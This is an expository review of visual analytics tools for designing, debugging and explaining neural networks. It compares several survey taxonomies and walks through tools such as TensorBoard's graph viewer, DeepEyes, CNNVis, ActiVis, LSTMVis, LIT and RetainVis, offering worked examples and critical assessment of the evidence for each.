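| Step | Liu and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranger notices wrong answers | None | None | After building | Using the deployed model |
| The developer compares day and night accuracy | Diagnosis | None | During: diagnosis | Evaluation |
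| She looks at what the network responds to | Understanding | Feature understanding | During: understanding | Evaluation |
| She checks the training photographs | None | None | Before: data quality | Data preparation |
| She checks the loss during training | Diagnosis | Training analysis | During: diagnosis | Training |
| She adds photographs and retrains | Refinement | None | Before: data quality, then during: steering | Data preparation, with "edit data" as the action |
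| She compares the old and new networks | Understanding | Architecture understanding, loosely | During: steering, loosely | Evaluation |

Garcia and colleagues' scheme covers the fewest steps but describes feature understanding in the most detail. It treats which parts of one photograph mattered and how the whole network reaches its decisions as separate questions, so a developer who already knows she needs a heatmap will find the right methods quickly.

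Yuan and colleagues list OoDAnalyzer, which is suitable for checking the training photographs. It detects test images that the training data don't cover well and shows them in a grid with other images, so that the user can work out why they occur. They categorize the tool under "before model building", but the developer in the example would use it only after the network had failed.

The ranger takes part in only one of the seven steps. A tool made for her would probably show the network's answers but not its internal workings, as tools "after model building" usually do. She could then document that the network fails at night but not trace the failures to the training data. None of the four schemes has a category for passing a user's complaint to the person who can change the network.

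### Five pathways from display to action

Xing and colleagues use their codes to trace "knowledge injection pathways". In each one, a display shows data from some stage of the work, the user learns something from it, and an action then changes the data, the model or the way people use the model. They describe five common pathways, and a paper can follow more than one, so the counts add up to more than the 184 papers.

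| Pathway | Papers | What the user typically changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering development | 118 | Settings, features or training data |
| Annotating labels | 36 | Labels |
| Supporting language tasks | 40 | The model, or the prompt given to a finished model |
| Acting outside the tool | 23 | Parameters, code or data |
| Explanation only | 28 | Nothing, as far as the paper reports |

Steering development is the largest group. Xing and colleagues give its share as 80%, but they assign only 118 of 184 papers (64%) to development alone. Adding the papers on both development and deployment brings the share to 80%.

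Of these 118 papers, 95 show data from evaluating a trained model. Only 33 show data from data preparation, 25 from preparation for learning and 27 from training. The most common action is adjusting hyperparameters (39), followed by changing features (28), selecting samples (25) and editing data (20). Larger changes are less common. About 15 papers report a new architecture, 12 a different algorithm and 10 a different training objective.

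Xing and colleagues conclude that the field gives too much support to diagnosing symptoms, such as poor test results, and too little to treating causes, which often lie in the data. The counts only partly support this conclusion, because a display of test results can be a good way to find a fault in the data. The developer with the misclassified crows, for example, found wrong labels by starting from a confusion matrix, which is an evaluation display. The low counts for the early stages do show that few tools help a developer find such faults before she has spent time and money on training.

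In 89% of the papers on labelling, users act within the tool. Of the 36 tools, 22 show neither the correct labels nor the network's predictions directly, though many of these show how correct and incorrect predictions are distributed. Xing and colleagues recommend always showing the prediction so that annotators can concentrate on cases where they disagree with the network, but they also ask whether this might bias the annotators. Hiding predictions can therefore be sensible, and the ornithologist who relabelled the crows did not see the network's answers for this reason.

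For language tasks, 15 of the 40 papers report actions in development, 12 in deployment and 3 in both. In deployment, the user rewrites a prompt, looks at the new output and tries again, while the model's weights stay the same. Most of these tools offer a text box and an output but hardly anything to explain why a prompt worked.

In 23 papers, users acted outside the tool when a display gave them information but no way to act on it. They set parameters elsewhere in 13 papers, wrote code in 11 and supplied data in 11. This could be a gap in the tools, but Xing and colleagues also think people may simply prefer to make some changes in code.

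In 50 of the 184 papers (27.2%), understanding never leads to a reported change. Of these, 28 report no action and 22 mention one only as a possibility. The user may still act later, and Xing and colleagues ask whether explanation alone is sometimes enough, for example when a regulator audits a model. The remaining 72.8% include papers in which users only edited prompts, so the share of papers in which the model itself stays the same is probably higher than 27.2%.

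Xing and colleagues coded whether a paper reports an action, not whether the action improved the model. They call their survey unequivocal evidence for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, but this coding can't settle the doubts that Subramonyam and Hullman raised about how far such results generalise.

### During training, in deployment and in particular fields

Hohman and colleagues, whose four purposes cut across all these schemes, classify when the tools are used as either during or after training. Most of the evidence concerns use after training. In 2017, Liu and colleagues found that most tools showed only the final results or a single snapshot of the model. Of the 118 development papers in the 2026 survey, 27 (23%) display data from training, though not necessarily live.

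Training a network can take days or weeks, and a developer who monitors it can notice problems early, stop the run and change the settings. This monitoring is hard to support because a long run produces many snapshots, and somebody has to decide which ones to compare. An expert also cannot watch the whole run. Liu and colleagues suggest that software should detect anomalies and notify the expert, but they note that reliable detection was still an open research problem.

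The balance between development and deployment has changed more clearly. Of Xing and colleagues' 184 papers, 118 are about development, 37 about deployment and 29 about both. They also give rough estimates by period:

| Period | Development | Deployment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2019–2021 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| 2022–2025 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

About half of the recent papers deal with deployed models in some way. Much of the growth in this work comes from large language models. Almost no tools let users interact through prompts before 2022, but Xing and colleagues list 20 papers from 2024 and 2025 with tools that do.

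The intended users have changed as well. Xing and colleagues sort them into developers, end users and third parties, but report trends instead of totals. Developers dominated until about 2020, while end users appeared mainly in papers on explaining predictions to domain experts. In 2024 and 2025, end users were a main audience in nearly half the papers on deployment. Third parties, such as outside evaluators, remain rare.

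These surveys don't show whether most visual analytics tools are general or made for a specific field. Tools for exploring a model's results in some application make up more than half of Yuan and colleagues' collection, but Xing and colleagues excluded papers that only solve a problem in a particular field. Most of the explanation tools that La Rosa and colleagues reviewed are general.

### Crowded and nearly empty combinations

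The most common combination of task and stage is evaluating a trained model to understand it or find its errors. It includes the 36 works on feature understanding from 2018 and the 95 development papers with evaluation displays in 2026. Even among the 28 papers that only explain, 23 use data from evaluation. One practical reason may be that evaluation produces so much data, since every test example comes with an answer, a label and a set of activations.

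In 2018 there was little work on data quality, at least for deep learning. It has since become a recognised task. Yuan and colleagues' survey includes 31 papers on it, and Xing and colleagues' survey includes 33 development papers with displays of data preparation. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found only six papers on feature selection before training, and less interest in it after 2016, because neural networks mostly learn their own features.

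Several other combinations are nearly empty:

- Keeping a history of the work. Only about 15 of the 184 papers let users save, restore or manage earlier versions of a model, although developers try many versions and often need to go back to one.
- Choosing what to label. Only about eight papers have the model suggest which examples a person should label next.
- Understanding the architecture of recurrent networks. In 2018, Garcia and colleagues knew of no tool for this. The gap matters less now, since these networks have become rare in new papers.
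- Connecting the use of a language model with its training. Xing and colleagues found no tool in which a user could turn a prompt that failed into an instruction for further training.

A combination of task and stage that has no visual analytics tools doesn't always need one. Developers may be happy to change an architecture in code, and a program can search for good hyperparameters without a person watching. The need is clearer for failed prompts, because the user who discovers the failure often can't retrain the model and has to pass the problem on to somebody else.

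## Developers who design and train networks

Developers can change any part of a network, but they often have to guess which change will help. Garcia and colleagues note that a small change to a hyperparameter can considerably alter a network's performance, and that a poor choice may force the developer to restart training from the beginning. Most of the tools described here date from 2016 to 2018, when a typical research network sorted images into ten or a thousand classes. Only some of their displays also suit the far larger models of 2026.

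### Checking the architecture

Developers who describe a network in code first need to check that the code builds the network they intended. TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks, turns the code into a graph of operations, such as multiplication, and the arrays of numbers that pass between them. Even the graph of a single layer is hard to follow, because it also has nodes for initializing, reading, updating and logging the weights.

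The TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which is part of TensorBoard, turns this graph into a readable diagram. Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, describe how it works:

1. The tool takes constants and logging nodes out of the layout. Each of them connects to only one other operation, so removing them doesn't break any path through the graph.
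2. It groups operations by name. Developers were already giving operations names like file paths, such as "weights/read", to help with debugging. Everything under "weights" goes into one box, which the user can open.
3. It merges all the lines between two boxes into one and arranges the inside of each box separately. The rest of the diagram therefore stays stable when the user opens a box.
4. It moves boxes that connect to almost everything, such as those for computing gradients or saving the network, to one side. Small icons replace their lines, and the user can move the boxes back.
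5. It highlights structures that occur more than once, so that the user can recognise identical layers.

One demonstration shows an image classifier as a short chain of boxes, from the input images through the convolutional layers to the prediction.

Wongsuphasawat and colleagues started from the diagrams that Google researchers drew by hand to understand and share their designs. They later collected feedback through an internal Google questionnaire, a mailing list and public comments, but their presentation of the tool does not give the number of respondents. One user, whose code had "layers of functions and configs", wanted to check that it had produced the intended network. Another looked up the name of an array to follow its values elsewhere. People also used screenshots to explain their models in tutorials and in questions on a programmers' forum. Many repeatedly renamed their operations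 until the diagram matched their idea of the network, especially before showing it to others.

Without those names, the tool has little basis for grouping operations in the diagram. The diagram also shows only how the parts of the network connect, so mislabelled training data does not change it.

A more recent tool, DeepFlow, lets developers check an architecture visually before they run it. It combines parts of the network into "supernodes" to keep large designs manageable. Calò and De Russis (2025) tested it with 16 deep learning developers, who found it intuitive and liked it for quick prototyping.

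### Watching a training run

Once training starts, TensorBoard plots the loss, the accuracy and averages such as the mean weight in each layer. Developers can use the loss curves to detect overfitting, but not to determine which layer to change.

DeepEyes was an early attempt to show what each layer is doing during training. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) designed it with machine learning experts, but do not report how many there were or where they worked. The experts were more interested in the patterns that filters detect than in individual neurons and their connections. After these discussions, Pezzotti and colleagues decided that the tool should help developers find five things: layers that have become stable, filters that contribute nothing, patterns that the network misses, layers that are too large, and places where the network has too many or too few layers.

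To find stable layers, DeepEyes takes small patches from the training images in every batch and records how strongly each filter in a layer responds. It divides each response by the total, which gives every filter a share p_i, and then computes the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If a layer's four filters respond to a patch with values of 8, 1, 1 and 0, their shares of the total response are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the perplexity is about 1.9. It would be 1 if only one filter responded and 4 if all four responded equally. Low perplexity means that the filters have specialised.

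DeepEyes draws a histogram of these values for each layer and colours the bars that have grown or shrunk. Pezzotti and colleagues demonstrated this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. After 10 batches, the first layer was becoming more specialised and the second less so, because it was still adjusting to changes in the first. After 300 batches, the first layer's histogram was stable and the second's was changing only slightly. The developer could then examine both layers while the network continued to train.

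A layer may still be learning after its histogram stops changing, because perplexity depends only on how evenly the response is spread across the filters. The histogram would look the same if two filters swapped patterns or if all of them responded twice as strongly.

Two of the researchers behind DeepEyes later worked on monitoring the training of generative models, which produce images or other data. *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (Prasad, Vilanova and Pezzotti, 2024) uses projections to inspect a model's internal representations during training. The aim is to detect biases and other problems before the developer spends computing time on a full run.

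### Finding the cause of a failed run

A training run can also stop improving, leaving the developer with a flat loss curve, unhelpful weights, and many possible explanations.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built CNNVis partly for developers who design and train networks. They consulted six deep learning researchers, three of them co-authors, every two weeks for a year. The researchers asked for an overview of what the neurons had learned, with similar neurons grouped. They also wanted to see how strongly neurons responded to each class, how layers combined simple features into complex ones, and how gradients and weights changed.

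The researchers asked for the lines between neurons to be bundled but didn't know how, so the team first bundled lines that ran close together on the screen. The researchers realised only after seeing this version that they wanted to bundle lines with similar weights. This is a good reason not to rely on interviews alone in a formative study.

CNNVis takes a snapshot of a network and its training data. It computes each neuron's average activation for each class, then clusters neurons with similar averages across the classes. The user can view a cluster as a set of image patches that activate its neurons strongly, or as a matrix of neurons and classes. Green and red lines between clusters show positive and negative weights.

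One of the six researchers used CNNVis on a network that he had been unable to train. The network was a variant of one with ten convolutional layers that sorted small colour images into ten classes. He had replaced the loss function, and training had got stuck at a loss of about 2.0. He had tried printing debugging information during training but had eventually given up.

A developer using CNNVis first coloured the lines by how much each weight had changed relative to its size, and saw that the weights were hardly changing outside the top two layers. He then coloured the lines by the weights themselves and saw that nearly all were negative. Some of the activation matrices were blank, meaning their neurons had zero activation for every class. The share of such neurons grew from the lower layers to the higher ones. He checked the summed inputs to these neurons and found that they were always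 negative.

Training had stopped because the gradients were zero. The neurons replaced negative sums with zero, so each layer passed on only zeros and positive numbers. If a neuron receives 3 and 2 and its weights are −0.4 and −0.1, the sum is −1.4 and the activation is zero. A slight change to either weight leaves the activation at zero, so the gradient is also zero and training doesn't change the weights.

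The researcher added batch normalisation, which rescales the sums in each layer so that they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained successfully and reached an error rate of 9.43%, compared with 11.33% for the original design.

The recovery is consistent with his diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because batch normalisation helps many networks train, and a developer might have tried it without knowing the cause. The lower error rate doesn't measure what CNNVis contributed, because the new network differed from the original in both its loss function and its normalisation.

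Liu and colleagues report that the researchers needed one or two hours to become fully familiar with CNNVis, and that two of them at first mistook a cluster for a single neuron. The tool shows one snapshot of a training run, so the developer has to know which moment to examine. Pezzotti and colleagues report that it also needs hours of preprocessing, so developers can't use it to watch a network as it trains.

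Much the same team then built DGMTracker, which covers the whole training run (*Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models*, Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017). It is mainly for generative models, whose loss is especially likely to become infinite or undefined. The team held three workshops with 20 experts: seven from a machine learning group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, six from Microsoft Research Asia and seven from another Tsinghua group, which works on images and video. They then spent six months developing the tool with the machine learning group, two of whose members were co-authors of the paper.

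The experts wanted to move from the overall loss to the behaviour of particular neurons, follow data through the layers, spot outliers and see how neurons affect each other. One said that the hardest errors to find start in one or a few neurons and spread through the network. The averages in TensorFlow's charts can hide such neurons. If 999 neurons have an activation of 1 and one has an activation of 500, the layer's average is only about 1.5.

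DGMTracker treats every activation, weight and gradient as a time series. There can be millions of these, so it draws a sample chosen to reduce clutter but keep the outliers. When the user selects a suspicious neuron, an algorithm estimates how much other neurons contributed to its output, so the user can trace the problem back. But a bug in the code or a numerical error in the software can cause the same problem, and the user would then see only its effects in the neurons.

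All 20 experts belonged to research groups. Engineers who maintain a product and retrain the same network every month might have asked for something else, such as an alert when a run differs from the previous one.

### Changing the design

A developer may also want to improve a network that trains without problems. In DeepEyes, she starts with a stable layer and looks at a heatmap with one cell for each filter. Colour shows either the filter's strongest response so far or how often it responds strongly. This helps her find filters that are useless because they never respond or because they respond to everything.

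A second display, the filter map, places filters close together if they respond to the same patches. To measure the similarity of two filters, DeepEyes adds up the smaller of their two responses to each patch and divides by the sum of the larger responses. If one filter's responses to three patches are 4, 0 and 2 and the other's are 2, 0 and 2, their similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. If many filters have a similarity close to 1, the layer may be too large.

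In the digit network, 10 of the 20 filters in the first layer had very low responses after 100 batches. Pezzotti and colleagues cut this layer to 10 filters and a later layer from 500 to 100. After 2,000 batches, the smaller network and the original were both 98.2% accurate.

Their medical example is more convincing because they could compare their result with another research team's experience. That team had trained a network to find dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. In DeepEyes, the two classes were already well separated before the last two layers, so Pezzotti and colleagues removed one of these layers and retrained the network. Its accuracy remained at 95.9%, and it made predictions much faster. They later learned from the other team that it had reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications.

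The tool can also help developers adapt an existing network to a new problem. Pezzotti and colleagues examined a network that had been trained to recognise objects and was now learning to recognise styles of photograph, such as "romantic" or "vintage". The edge and colour detectors in its first layer were still useful. In the fifth layer, hardly any filter responded to geometric compositions, and a filter for faces didn't help because faces appear in photographs of many styles. These findings suggest which layers to retrain, but Pezzotti and colleagues do not report whether retraining them improved accuracy.

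The displays can also be misleading. DeepEyes distinguishes classes by colour, which becomes difficult with many classes, and its projections can misplace points. The developer also has to retrain the network to check her conclusions. *A Methodology for Neural Network Architectural Tuning Using Activation Occurrence Maps* (2019) describes a procedure that goes from the first layer to the last and retrains the network after every modification. This is easy if the network trains in ten minutes, but if each run takes three weeks, changing ten layers this way takes 30 weeks.

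### Comparing versions

After several such changes, the developer has several networks and must choose one. In the CNNVis study, one of the researchers compared versions of the same network with different numbers of neurons per layer:

| Neurons per layer, relative to the original | Error rate | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | 12.33% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 2 times as many | 11.47% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
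| Original | 11.33% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Half | 12.61% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| A quarter | 17.39% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The figures alone show that the widest network overfits, because its test loss is much higher than its training loss, and that the narrowest is too small. CNNVis helped the researcher locate these problems. In the lower layers of the widest network, several neurons had learned almost the same feature, so these layers were candidates for narrowing. In the last convolutional layer of the narrowest network, some neurons responded about equally to cars and trucks. Liu and colleagues do not report a test in which he narrowed only the layers he had identified.

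He also compared networks of different depths and found that doubling the number of convolutional layers raised the error rate to 14.77%. In several consecutive layers of the deeper network, nearly all the weights were positive. Since the inputs to these layers were never negative, the sums were mostly positive too, and the neurons passed them on unchanged. Several layers that only multiply and add can do no more than one such layer, so he concluded that some of these layers were redundant.

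Some differences between versions are too small for a developer to tell which design is better. On a test set of 10,000 images, for example, the original network made 1,133 errors and the one with twice as many neurons made 1,147.

Networks with the same overall accuracy can also make very different errors. If two networks each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 images but share only 400 of these errors, then one network is right and the other wrong on 1,200 images. To compare such networks, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built VAC-CNN, a tool that combines performance figures with visual explanations. They note that most earlier tools could compare only two networks at a time, while theirs can compare more.

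Developers commonly use experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases for everyday comparisons of training runs. Trackers record the settings and measurements of each run and plot the curves of many runs together. Developers can pick out the runs with the lowest loss and check which settings they share, though this usually doesn't explain why those settings worked. Trackers may be one reason Xing and colleagues found so few research tools for managing earlier versions of a model.

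### Which displays still work for large models

Since 2018, the largest models have grown from millions of weights to hundreds of billions or more. Meanwhile, research on visualising models has concentrated on results. In *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed 128 papers on model visualisation from 2010 to 2024. Of these, 93.8% show a model's outputs and 69.5% use displays to evaluate performance. Displays of a model's structure, weights and internal activity became more common after 2017 but have declined in recent years.

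That decline is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found only 11 to 16 papers a year after 2016, so a single paper can change a year's percentage by six to nine points. They also used language models to label most of the papers, and the models made some mistakes on papers that people had labelled. If the decline is real, scale may be part of the reason, but they did not test this. They found that papers on internal workings receive more citations per year than their number would suggest, which makes a simple loss of interest less likely.

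The designs of the older displays give some idea of how well they suit a large language model:

| Display | What makes it harder to read | Use for a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | More runs | Works, because the size of the model doesn't matter |
| Nested diagram of the architecture | More kinds of layer | Works, because identical layers can share one box |
| Heatmap with a cell for each neuron | More neurons | Works for one layer at a time |
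| Projection of sampled inputs | More varied inputs | Works for a sample, but the user may miss rare problems |
| Matrix of neurons and classes | More classes | Doesn't work without new categories |
| Lines between neurons | More connections | Works only for small parts of the model |

The DeepEyes heatmap can display large layers, but it is harder to use for models with many of them. Pezzotti and colleagues calculated that a layer with 4,096 filters fits into a square of 320 by 320 pixels, with 5 by 5 pixels for each filter. At that scale, a layer with 50,000 neurons would need about 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, which still fits on a large screen. But a model with 100 such layers would have 100 heatmaps, and developers would have to choose which ones to look at.

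The matrix in CNNVis has a more basic problem, which is the number of classes it can show. Liu and colleagues considered it hard to read with more than 100 classes, and a language model chooses each word or piece of a word from a list that often has around 100,000 entries. With one column per entry, the matrix would be unreadable, and most columns would have no clear meaning for the developer. She could use broader categories of text instead, but would have to define them first. Researchers who study language models' internal workings have developed other displays for this purpose.

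Nested diagrams remain useful, partly because large models have to run on many chips. Graphcore's *Viewing an Operations Graph* describes the chip maker's viewer, which lets users open and close the layers of a TensorFlow model much as the Graph Visualizer does. The viewer also shows which part of the model runs in each stage of the computation and what data pass between the stages. Users can colour operations by the resources they use, such as processor cycles. Developers can therefore use the diagram to find resource-heavy operations and check that the parts connect correctly.

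The cost of large training runs also makes it more important to catch failures early, and some researchers want software to do this. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training*, criticise existing tools for either detecting problems only after training or only collecting data that a person must analyse. Their system monitors training and repairs problems automatically. If such systems become reliable, developers may need displays mainly for failures the software can't repair and for checking its repairs.

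An AI agent could take over more of this work, for example by reading the logs, proposing a cause and starting a new run. It could use the recorded numbers directly, without a chart. Zhang and colleagues' system is evidence that researchers are automating the inspection of training, but it doesn't show how often developers now leave it to AI agents.

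## Practitioners and domain experts who apply existing networks

Practitioners and domain experts both work with networks that other people designed. Practitioners usually want to know how a network performs on their own data and which groups of inputs it gets wrong, and they can often retrain it or choose another. Domain experts, such as doctors, more often have to judge whether a single prediction is sound, so they want to know what led to it and what would change it.

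### Comparing single inputs with groups

Engineers at Facebook could train a network on the company's machine learning platform without writing code. They picked a ready-made workflow, entered the location of their data and a few settings, and received figures such as the accuracy at the end. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool for users of this platform who also wanted to see what happened inside the network.

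More than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook helped develop ActiVis over twelve months. Some liked to follow single inputs through a network, often test cases they had collected and knew the correct answers to. Others preferred to look at groups of inputs, such as all articles on one topic, because a single article represented as thousands of numbers means little to a person.

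ActiVis displays a table in which each row is an input or a group of inputs, each column is a neuron in the layer the user has chosen, and darker cells mean stronger activations. Users can define a group by a word in the text, a label, an age range or the network's prediction. A group's cell shows the average activation of its inputs. For example, if two correctly classified questions activate a neuron at 0.9 and 0.7, their group's cell shows 0.8, while a misclassified question with an activation of 0.1 has a lighter cell.

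But a group's average can hide differences between its inputs, just as TensorBoard's layer averages can hide a single faulty neuron. Kahng and colleagues first tried to solve this by adding more statistics for each neuron, but some of the Facebook researchers warned that these could also be misleading. The team then added a projection that shows each input as a separate point.

In an invented example, a user called Susan trains a network to sort questions into six types. The network wrongly classifies many questions about numbers as requests for descriptions. Susan reads these questions and sees that they often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?". She suspects that the network can't distinguish the different uses of this phrase, so she groups all questions that begin with it. The group's row shows no clear pattern, and she goes on to train networks with other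 settings.

That last step is weaker than it looks because the group contains several types of question, so its average would be blurred even if the network separated them perfectly. Susan should split the group by the correct type and compare the rows. If "What is" questions about numbers have nearly the same activations as "What is" questions about descriptions, her suspicion is probably right.

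Kahng and colleagues also observed three Facebook employees using ActiVis on their own data and models in one-hour sessions. Two were software engineers working on networks that detect what the writer of a message wants, such as a ride. Both liked being able to compare their test cases, such as "Let's take a cab", with other messages. One also found that some words he had expected to activate the network strongly barely activated it. The third, a data scientist, noticed that texts with very different content produced similar activations and that some neurons were not active at all. She decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues do not report whether this improved the network.

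These sessions are better evidence than Susan's story because real employees examined models that mattered to their work. But the tool's designers chose the participants and introduced them to the tool, and an hour is too short to show whether anyone would use it again. Kahng and colleagues put ActiVis on the company's platform but give no usage figures, and their long-term study was still only planned.

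### Selecting a phrase and finding its matches

LSTMVis, a tool by Strobelt and colleagues for recurrent networks, helps users check a guess about what a network has learned. Suppose a user suspects that a network trained only to predict the next word has also learned to recognise noun phrases. She first selects an example in a text, such as "a very marked improvement", and sets an activation threshold. LSTMVis draws each neuron's activation as a line along the text and picks out the neurons that stay at or above the threshold for the whole selection. She can also require these neurons to be below the threshold just before or just after the selection, which excludes neurons that are active nearly all the time.

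LSTMVis then searches the data for other phrases that activate the same neurons, and lists the 50 best matches. It ranks phrases by how many of the selected neurons they activate, and breaks ties in favor of phrases that activate fewer other neurons. If the user's selection has four active neurons, a phrase that activates all four and 100 others therefore ranks above one that activates three of the four and no others, though the second pattern is arguably more similar.

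The user judges the matches by comparing them with annotations, such as labels that mark each word as a noun, verb or adjective. LSTMVis shows these annotations as colours next to the matched phrases. Strobelt and colleagues tried this on newspaper text with a network that had 650 neurons per layer. All the matches for their noun phrase were also noun phrases, although they began with different words.

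One selection is a small sample, and Strobelt and colleagues say that LSTMVis can give clues but can't confirm a hypothesis. They therefore checked this hypothesis outside the tool. They recorded which neurons were active for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data, and a projection of these patterns largely separated the two kinds of phrase.

Practitioners can use LSTMVis to find faults in their networks. A genomics researcher contacted the LSTMVis team after they put the tool online. He had trained a network on a DNA sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs to predict where proteins bind. With the tool, he noticed that one layer used very few of its neurons and that another showed distortions from a badly aligned convolutional layer. He used both observations to plan his next experiments.

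His data also revealed some limits of a tool designed for text. A base pair carries much less information than a word, and distant parts of the sequence can affect each other. The team added a zoom, axes that adjust to different ranges of activation, and any number of annotation rows, so that he could compare predicted and actual binding sites.

Strobelt and colleagues are unusual in reporting what happened after they released LSTMVis. About 5,600 people visited the website in the first week, and it had around 19,500 page views after 300 days. The number of visitors is a poor estimate of the number of users, because only about 10% of visitors tried the online demonstration, and most of those stayed with the data sets from the introductory video. More than 95 people copied the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to make their own changes. Other researchers used LSTMVis to study business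 processes and vague language in privacy policies.

LSTMVis becomes hard to read with more than about 500 neurons. It is designed for recurrent networks, which are now rare in new papers, but the method needs only one vector for each word, so it could in principle also work for one layer of a transformer.

### Probing a language model

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT, a Google tool that focuses on a language model's behaviour and may suit practitioners who don't want to inspect neurons. Users can search a data set, compute accuracy for any part of it, and edit an example to see immediately how the model's answer changes. LIT also offers feature attribution, projections and displays of attention weights.

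Tenney and colleagues first examine how well a model judges film reviews that contain "not". The model is a version of BERT, an early transformer, trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They find 56 such reviews, and the model classifies all of them correctly. In one sentence, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", feature attribution suggests that "not" and "ultimate" matter most. Deleting "not" changes the prediction from negative to strongly positive, while keeping "not" but replacing "ultimate" with "worst" makes it mildly positive.

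The edits are a useful check on the attribution scores, which are only estimates. But the test is small, and a model that gets 5% of such reviews wrong would still get all 56 right about 6% of the time (0.95⁵⁶). LIT can generate edited examples automatically, for instance by replacing words with their opposites, so a practitioner could extend the test to hundreds of sentences.

The second demonstration compares subgroups. The model must identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about a worker, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. Tenney and colleagues select sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and the occupation is one where fewer than 25% of workers are women. The model resolves 83% of the male pronouns correctly but only 37.5% of the female ones.

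The same approach helps practitioners choose between models, since LIT can show two side by side on the same data. Suppose one model classifies 92% of all reviews correctly but only 70% of those with a negation, while another scores 91% and 88%. A company whose customers often write phrases like "not bad" might prefer the second model, despite its lower overall accuracy.

In the third demonstration, Tenney and colleagues search the training data for the origin of a model's error. The model, which summarises news, writes that a cricketer "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieves the 25 training examples whose internal vectors are most similar to the model's at this point in the summary. These examples contain "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues take these counts as a sign that the training data favoured the wrong phrase.

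This explanation is plausible but unproven. Articles about captains contain the word "captain", so the search would probably have found similar examples even if those examples had nothing to do with the error. To test the explanation, someone would have to retrain the model without them. Data scientists do not always run such checks, and a convincing display can mislead them when they don't.

Tenney and colleagues carried out all three demonstrations themselves, so these show what a skilled user can do with LIT but not how practitioners use it. The tool has outlived many research prototypes. PAIR, the Google team behind it, renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool when it began to handle images and tables as well as text. According to PAIR's *Releases*, it can handle 100,000 examples, up from about 10,000 originally. Later versions can estimate how much each word, sentence or paragraph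 of a prompt contributed to the text a model generated, and support model families such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

In March 2026, the project page for PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* (LIT) still described it as "under active development by a small team" and as a research project, not an official Google product. Practitioners who build LIT into their daily work therefore depend on a few people continuing to maintain it.

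### Explaining one patient's risk

Only 10 of the 67 explanation tools in La Rosa and colleagues' survey were for end users such as doctors. *RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) is an early attempt to build such a tool with medical experts. It is intended for physicians, other health professionals and medical researchers. The team included medical experts and met every week. The medical experts proposed questions about patients, and their colleagues in deep learning and visualisation turned these into tasks for the tool.

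RetainVis works with a recurrent network that predicts whether a patient will receive a first diagnosis of heart failure in the next six months. The data come from South Korea's national health insurance and list the diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions from each visit as codes. The network gives each code a contribution score and adds the scores up to a total s, from which it computes the risk:

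risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose high blood pressure contributes 1.2, a heart drug 0.5 and an injury −0.7. The total is 1.0, which gives a risk of 0.73. Removing the injury would raise the total to 1.7 and the risk to 0.85 if the other scores stayed the same. The other scores can change too, because the network computes them from the whole record, so RetainVis runs the network again whenever the user edits a record.

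A user can open a patient's history to see what drove a prediction. A line shows how the predicted risk changed from visit to visit, and symbols above and below it show how much each code contributed. She can add or delete codes and move visits to other dates to see what would change the prediction. She can also specify that certain codes should count more or less, and RetainVis then adjusts some of the network's weights in less than a second.

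Such an edit shows what would change the network's prediction, which may have little to do with what would help the patient. Kwon and colleagues found that bisoprolol, a common heart drug, is among the codes that contribute most to a high predicted risk, which makes sense because many people who take it already have heart problems. Deleting the prescription from the record might lower the predicted risk, but stopping the drug could be dangerous.

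It is also harder to judge whether a prediction is sound than the display suggests. Kwon and colleagues found that the best threshold for separating patients at risk from the others was near 0.2, by a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. A predicted risk of 0.3 is above that threshold and therefore a warning, though many people would read it as "probably not".

### What the medical experts could and couldn't do

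Kwon and colleagues demonstrate RetainVis with a fictitious data analyst who knows the medical field. She looks at 3,724 patients who later had heart failure and finds one whose predicted risk was only 0.076. The patient's record contains typical warning signs, such as high blood pressure, but also serious injuries and painkillers. She suspects that the injuries caused the low prediction, so she deletes them and the related drugs, moves some visits closer together, and increases the weight of four of the remaining medical codes. The predicted risk rises to 0.600.

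This result doesn't confirm her suspicion, because she made several changes at once and had the network raise the scores that increase the risk. She also knew that the patient had developed heart failure, so she knew which prediction to aim for. A fairer test would delete only the injuries, rerun the unchanged network, and repeat this for many other patients with injuries, including some who stayed healthy.

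Kwon and colleagues also corrected the network on two real patients it had misclassified, with medical experts choosing the codes to adjust. The average predicted risk in a test data set then rose from 0.812 to 0.814, which the team describes as an improvement in overall performance. But the average would also rise if the network gave healthy patients higher scores, so the increase doesn't show that accuracy improved.

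Two experts commented on the finished tool, and both had doubts. One said that contribution scores are one more thing for a doctor to look at and verify, which might slow a decision instead of helping. The other found some of the displays unintuitive and hard to interpret at first sight. This surprised the team, who had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses. Both would have preferred a simpler tool that picks out a few points for discussion, as a colleague might, and gives its reasons only when asked.

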